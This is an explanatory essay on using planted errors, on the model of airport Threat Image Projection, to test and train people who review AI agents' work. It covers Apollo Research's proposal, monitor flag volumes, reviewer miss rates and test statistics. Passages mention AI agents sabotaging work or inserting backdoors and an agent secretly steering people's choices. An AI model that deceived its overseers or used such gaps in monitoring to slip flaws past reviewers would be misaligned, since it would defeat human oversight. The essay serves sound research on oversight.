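Such lessons could achieve only so much even if people learned them perfectly. Stringham and colleagues looked for types of school mathematics problem that a system got wrong at least one time in three. Five types met this standard for the older GPT-3.5, accounting for 38% of its errors, but only one did for the more accurate GPT-4o, accounting for 11%. A lesson about that one type would not prepare people for the other 89% of GPT-4o's errors. Trainers may therefore have fewer patterns to teach as systems improve.

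General advice to be careful is easier to give, but the evidence for it is even weaker. In *Think First, Verify Always*, Aydin (2025) gave 76 adults a three-minute lesson on checking AI content and 75 others a lesson on ordinary computer security. On a quiz immediately afterwards, the first group scored 65% and the second 57%. The quiz asked what people should do in various situations but didn't measure how many AI errors they caught, and its scoring partly reflected the principles in the lesson.

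### Do the gains last, and do they reach new kinds of error?

Practice with a machine's failures can make people check it more, as it did for the spacecraft students, and can help them catch more errors of the kind they practised on. Feedback can also make them reject more correct answers. No published study seems to have shown a lasting improvement in catching kinds of error that people had not seen in training. The spacecraft students took their test in the same session as their training, and the chatbot students took theirs within minutes.

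Results so far are mixed on whether practice helps people catch new kinds of error. Varied examples helped students find unfamiliar threats in baggage, but practice with missed faults did not help people spot a wrong diagnosis.

An experiment could settle this fairly cheaply. Researchers could randomly assign reviewers to practise on a mixture of right and wrong AI answers with feedback, to practise on the same answers without feedback, or not to practise. A month later, everyone would review new answers, some right, some with familiar kinds of error and some with kinds the practice had left out. If reviewers without practice caught 60% of the unfamiliar errors, and each person judged only one such error, the researchers would need about 360 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 70%. They would need far fewer if each person judged several. The test must include right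 answers because reviewers who had merely become suspicious of everything would also catch more errors.

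## How could planted errors test and train people who review AI output?

A planted error is a mistake that someone puts into material on purpose, to test whether a reviewer catches it or to give the reviewer practice. TIP does this with pictures of weapons. In November 2026, Apollo Research, an organisation that studies the risks of advanced AI, proposed planting errors in the work of AI systems and cited TIP as a precedent.

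### Apollo Research's proposal

AI companies increasingly leave research and programming to AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision. In *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) want companies to report how well they still check this work. For one proposed measure, companies would plant flaws in controlled tests, such as a code change that secretly lets an attacker in, and report the share that both automated monitors and human reviewers miss. The paper cites TIP and also American clinical laboratories, which must analyse samples with known but undisclosed results alongside patients' samples.

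Apollo has planted failures in agents' work to test Anthropic's and OpenAI's monitors. According to Pistillo and colleagues, nobody has published a comparable test of the people who review what the monitors flag. Anthropic writes that it "did not run extensive evaluations" of its human review step, and OpenAI lists reliability standards for human reviewers as future work. Pistillo and colleagues also caution that such tests would probably overstate how much reviewers catch in everyday work, because people behave differently when they suspect a test. They cite a GAO report on covert tests of American airport screeners in support.

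The proposed figure has another weakness, which is that it might reveal little about the reviewers. Anthropic's monitors flag about 100,000 records of agents' work a week, and people review about 50 of them, selected by automated filtering. If a company counts a flaw as caught once a monitor has flagged it, reviewers could dismiss every planted flaw they saw without changing the result. If it counts only the flaws that a person confirms, then

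share caught = share that reaches a reviewer × share of those that the reviewer recognises

A company could catch 40% of planted flaws because 80% reach a reviewer, who recognises half of them, or because half reach a reviewer, who recognises 80%. It needs better reviewers in the first case and better monitors in the second. To test the reviewers, the company would have to put planted errors directly into their queue and report that result separately.

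A laboratory study suggests what such a test might find. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people with at least basic programming skills use a coding agent to write six short functions each. In two of the six, the agent's code contained a silent defect, a mistake that the supplied automatic checks did not expose. Participants knew that these checks covered only basic functions. They fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects, or 39%. In 34 of the 43 cases where they didn't, they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5, so asking reviewers how sure they are can't replace testing them.

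The 39% is not an estimate for reviewers at an AI company, who have different skills and do different work. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, a 2026 review of developers' oversight work, similarly criticizes the field, finding that most controlled studies of people overseeing AI use artificial checking tasks.

### How does reviewing AI output differ from screening bags?

Screeners look for guns, knives, bombs and a limited list of other items. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that nobody can write such a list for AI agents, because developers design them to work flexibly without step-by-step instructions. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) sorted the possible errors in experimental psychology papers alone into 62 categories. Some of these errors are omissions, whereas baggage screeners only have to find items that are present. A high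 score on planted errors therefore shows only that reviewers catch the kinds of error somebody thought to plant.

Reviewing code also takes much longer than screening a bag. Screeners decide in seconds, but participants in the study by Dissanayake and colleagues spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. The time it took to fix the code may explain part of that five-minute difference. The average screener in the airport study by Buser and colleagues saw 345 fictional threats in half a year, which is about 35 minutes of work at six seconds each. At 10.8 minutes each, 345 coding tasks would take 62 hours.

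People can also disagree about whether an AI's work contains an error, whereas a gun in a cabin bag is clearly a threat. Boston, Hanson and colleagues (2026) point out in *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable* that correctness in professional work is often a matter of judgement and that human reviewers disagree on borderline cases. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), which reports three studies of people checking an agent that operates a computer, adds that people's criteria for a correct result are subjective and change. A fair test has to leave out errors that experts dispute, so it will measure less of how reviewers handle the subtle cases where good judgement matters most.

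Prevalence depends on what the reviewer is looking for. Real weapons are rare at a checkpoint, but ordinary AI mistakes can be common. In *Tampered ML* (2026), Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues asked AI systems to choose the sounder of two experiment designs, and even the best two systems chose the flawed one about one time in eight. The researchers had removed many of the easy pairs, which raised the error rate, but a person checking verdicts like these would still see real errors every day. Planting more errors would do little to counter the prevalence effect, though it could still help measure how many the person catches. Deliberate sabotage by an AI agent is probably much rarer, so the comparison with weapons fits it better.

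The last difference is that TIP's fictional gun exists only on the screen, so nothing dangerous reaches the aircraft if the screener misses it, whereas a planted error in a report or program can do damage if the work is used. Someone therefore has to restore the correct version whatever the reviewer decides. The reviewer should then check the restored version, as screeners check the bag again after a hit, because the planted error may have distracted the reviewer from a genuine one.

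### How do researchers make a believable error?

TIP can merge any threat with any bag by multiplying two images, but there is no such formula for planting errors in text, where a changed figure or sentence must still fit everything around it.

Accounting is one of the easier fields in which to plant errors because its documents should agree with each other. Boston and colleagues used 120 sets of documents for fictional manufacturing companies, each with ten files such as invoices, purchase orders and bank statements. They left 20 sets clean and put exactly one error into each of the other 100. The five types of error were wrong totals, wrong unit prices, mismatched quantities, mismatched supplier details and inconsistent dates. Each type came in four levels of difficulty, from a large discrepancy to a barely noticeable one. A separate file recorded what the error was, which documents and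 fields it affected, and how a checker should be able to detect it. Independent checks confirmed that the clean sets contained no planted errors and that every other set contained its error in the right place.

Despite these precautions, the test material had a flaw. The software that built the test also counted hidden system files as documents, so each set seemed to have 20 documents instead of ten. One automated monitor flagged this in all 220 test runs. Because the flaw affected clean and faulty sets alike, it did not help reviewers tell them apart. If it had appeared only in the faulty sets, a reviewer could have used it to spot the tests, as a screener can use an artifact in a TIP image.

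Litvak planted ten errors in each of ten published psychology papers and gave the papers to AI reviewing systems. His first errors were far too easy to catch. He made harder ones by deleting text as well as changing it, for example by removing a sentence that explained how researchers had calculated their main measure. The best system caught 71 of the 100 errors, and all the systems together caught 93. The remaining seven were all omissions. In one paper, Litvak had deleted the statement that the researchers had reported all their measures, and no system flagged that it was missing.

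These results come from AI systems, so they don't show which errors people would find difficult. Litvak also admits that he did not check all 100 errors by hand, and that nobody knows how closely they resemble errors in real papers.

Ebadian and colleagues checked their errors more thoroughly. They used AI systems to extract the details of experiments from published machine-learning papers and write each one up as a proposal. The systems then planned a specific flaw before editing the text, so that the edit would change the method and not just the wording. The most common kind of flaw, in about a fifth of the proposals, changed a second factor along with the one under test, so nobody could tell which had caused the result. The median proposal was about 1,050 words long, and the median edit changed 2% of the text, or roughly 20 words.

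AI checkers rejected an edited proposal unless it met four conditions:

- The edit departed from what the original researchers had done.
- It would change the experiment that someone following the proposal would run.
- A reader could detect the flaw without looking up the original paper.
- No odd phrasing or other clue gave the edit away.

People with graduate-level training in machine learning then reviewed 210 pairs of original and edited proposals. They first chose the sounder design without knowing which was the original, then saw the intended flaw and judged whether it was real and important. They accepted 166 of the 210 pairs. Difficult pairs were overrepresented in the sample, and after adjusting for this, the researchers estimate that 86% of the whole set is valid (95% interval 81–91%). For most of the pairs they did not accept, the reviewers agreed that the method had changed but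 not that it was clearly worse.

If a company tested its staff with errors of this quality, a reviewer who caught every real flaw and correctly passed everything else would score only 86%. Removing easy items makes the problem worse. Among pairs that the three strongest AI systems in the comparison all got wrong, the human reviewers accepted only 66%. An item may be hard because the flaw is subtle or because there is no flaw, so difficulty alone is a poor reason to keep it. Ebadian and colleagues had only one person review each pair, but a company would be sensible to require at least two experts to agree on an error before it counts towards anyone's score.

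Finding a single planted flaw is also simpler than much real review work. A real proposal may have several interacting weaknesses, and a reviewer normally has no correct version to compare it with.

### How many planted errors would a fair test need?

Suppose a reviewer handles 50 items a week. Planting errors in 4% of them, a little above the usual rate for TIP, gives two tests a week. On average, cabin screeners needed 125 TIP events for a reliability of 0.7, which is enough to compare groups, and 214 for 0.8, the minimum for decisions about individuals. The table shows how long it would take to collect that many results at different rates.

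| Items with a planted error | Tests per week | 20 tests | 125 tests | 214 tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 2 | 10 weeks | 62.5 weeks | 107 weeks |
| 10% | 5 | 4 weeks | 25 weeks | 43 weeks |
| 20% | 10 | 2 weeks | 12.5 weeks | 21 weeks |

It is tempting to judge people sooner. If a reviewer catches 16 of the first 20 planted errors, the hit rate is 80%, but the 95% interval runs from about 58% to 92%. This comes from the Wilson formula, which works better than simpler methods for small samples:

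[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is 0.8, n is 20 and z is 1.96, which gives 0.75 ± 0.17, or about 58–92%. A reviewer with this result could be excellent or could miss two errors in five. If the reviewer caught 100 of 125, the interval would narrow to about 72–86%.

The figure of 125 comes from baggage screening and may not apply to reviewers of AI output. It depends mainly on how much people differ. If each reviewer gets a random selection of planted errors, the number of tests needed for a reliability of r is

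n = [r / (1 − r)] × [m(1 − m) − s²] / s²

where m is the average hit rate and s is the standard deviation of the reviewers' true hit rates. With an average of 80% and a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, a reliability of 0.7 takes 147 tests. If the standard deviation is 10 points, it takes only 35. Reviewers may well differ more than screeners, who have all passed the same kind of training and certification. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, people who called themselves advanced programmers fixed 57% of the silent defects and beginners fixed 17%, although these groups had only seven and six members. A company would need to run a trial and calculate its own number.

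Even these timetables may be too short for AI companies. All of Anthropic's reviewers together check about 50 records a week, so at a planting rate of 4%, they would need more than a year to produce 125 results.

### What should a programme look like?

The planted errors should be varied. In both the baggage experiment with five categories and the spacecraft simulation, practice on one kind of threat or failure helped little with other kinds. A reviewer who sees only wrong figures may learn to check figures and overlook a missing control group. The company should also keep replacing the errors, or reviewers will learn to recognize them, as British screeners apparently did with their test images. The errors should be kept secret for the same reason. Litvak published his to demonstrate the method and accepted that this would make them useless as a test.

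Real errors discovered after review are a good source of new planted errors. A company could make several variants of each, which would help with Litvak's worry that invented errors may not resemble natural ones.

The company also needs to give reviewers clean items so that it can count false alarms. Otherwise, someone who had merely become distrustful, like the students whose chatbot was always wrong, could score well. Ordinary work can't serve as clean items unless experts check it beforehand, because it may contain genuine errors. In Litvak's test, one version of GPT-5.5 made 704 comments and caught 66 planted errors, and nobody knows how many of its other comments were justified. TIP has the same problem with real bags. The programme would also need many clean items, because if a reviewer wrongly rejects two out of 20, the 95% interval for the false alarm rate is about 3–30%.

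Feedback should come as soon as the reviewer has signed off an item, and it should show the error beside the correct version. Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants the results of their first three tasks before they started three new ones. Participants fixed 28% of the silent defects in the first set and 51% in the second. The new tasks contained different defects, so the participants had not just memorised the answers. But every participant received feedback, so ordinary practice may explain some or all of the improvement.

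The effect of discovering an error may be brief. In the same study, some tasks contained a mistake that the automatic checks exposed. Participants fixed 12 out of 24 silent defects that came in the next task, but one out of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The second figure is uncertain because it comes from only six people, but it fits the finding that bursts of frequent targets help searchers only for a few dozen images. This pattern suggests that a few planted errors every week would do more for vigilance than a training day once a year.

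The feedback must also cover alarms that don't correspond to a planted error. A reviewer who reports suspicious code and reads "this was not a test" could conclude that the code is fine, a mistake that TIP messages can also encourage. The message should instead tell the reviewer to send the code for investigation.

Managers should start with the team's pooled results. Ten reviewers taking two tests a week each would produce 125 results in just over six weeks. If the team caught 85% of wrong figures but only 40% of omissions, the company would know to focus training on omissions long before it could rank individual reviewers fairly. In 2005, GAO similarly warned that covert test results could not serve as the only measure of an individual screener's performance, or even an airport's.

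Finally, someone other than the people who run the programme should check it. An outside team could plant errors from its own collection, much as covert tests check TIP. The company could also compare reviewers' scores with the number of real errors later found in work they approved. If reviewers who score well on planted errors let through as many real ones as those who score badly, the planted errors don't test the ability to catch real errors. Pistillo and colleagues want independent or government assessors to examine what companies report. GAO's finding that American airports did not submit complete TIP results, even though TSA policy required it, supports their view.

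### What are the objections?

One objection is the time required. If a reviewer checks ten stored items with planted errors and ten clean ones each week, at 10.8 minutes per item, the tests take 3.6 hours. Planting errors in real work adds less time because the reviewer has to read the work anyway, but it still requires a second look at the corrected version. Experts also have to make and validate the errors.

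*Counting the Bandages* (2026) describes an experiment in which an AI reviewer could check the nine lines behind a draft, at a stated three minutes per line, and a missed error wasted ten hours. Checking everything took 27 minutes, so it saved time on average if more than 27/600, or 4.5%, of drafts contained an error. By the same reasoning, 3.6 hours of tests a week would be worthwhile if they prevented one ten-hour error about every three weeks. If an error could cause a disaster, the tests would be worthwhile even if they prevented one very occasionally.

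The AI reviewer in that experiment also checked more when the researchers told it, truthfully, that errors were more common. People might do the same. Planting errors in 20% of items could then make reviewers more careful but slower with all their work. Their scores during the programme might also not reflect how they would perform if the company stopped it.

Reviewers have the least time in an emergency. Pistillo and colleagues give the example of an incident that produces 5,000 flags at a company whose staff review about 50 a week. At that rate, the flags would take 100 weeks to review, though staff could presumably speed up. A company should be able to suspend the tests at such moments.

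The tests could also breed distrust. Reviewers may resent them, especially if pay or promotion depends on the score. They may also form too low an opinion of the AI, since an agent whose work contains planted errors 20% of the time looks much less reliable than it is. A more serious danger is that someone who finds a real backdoor may assume it is a test and not report it urgently. Companies can reduce these problems by telling reviewers that the tests exist and how managers will use the results, and by identifying each planted error afterwards. Airport screeners also know about TIP. But none of these studies measured how regular testing affects reviewers' trust in the AI or in their employer.

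The hardest objection to answer is that reviewers will approve some planted errors. A reviewer who sees ten a week and catches 80% will approve two a week, or about 100 a year. If the company fails to remove one in 100 of those, about one planted error per reviewer will end up in use each year. If that error is a backdoor, it could do more harm than all the testing prevents.

The safest arrangement is to plant errors only in a separate copy that nobody can publish or run. The company would record every change, as Boston and colleagues did, and release only the original. Other AI agents must also be unable to access the copy, because they might build on the faulty version within minutes. The copy still has to look like live work, or reviewers will learn to recognise the tests.

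Planted errors are hardest to arrange for major decisions. Pistillo and colleagues also suggest giving senior staff deliberately flawed proposals from AI agents, for example to release a new system, and measuring how often the staff reject them. They cite a trial in which people chose the option that their AI agent secretly favoured 86% of the time. That figure is worrying but hard to interpret without knowing how often people would have chosen the same option without the agent. A company that makes 20 such decisions a year and plants a flaw in one out of five would get only four results a year, each with a risk that someone acts on the flawed proposal. Practising on past decisions with altered evidence would be safer and produce more results, but everyone would know it was an exercise.
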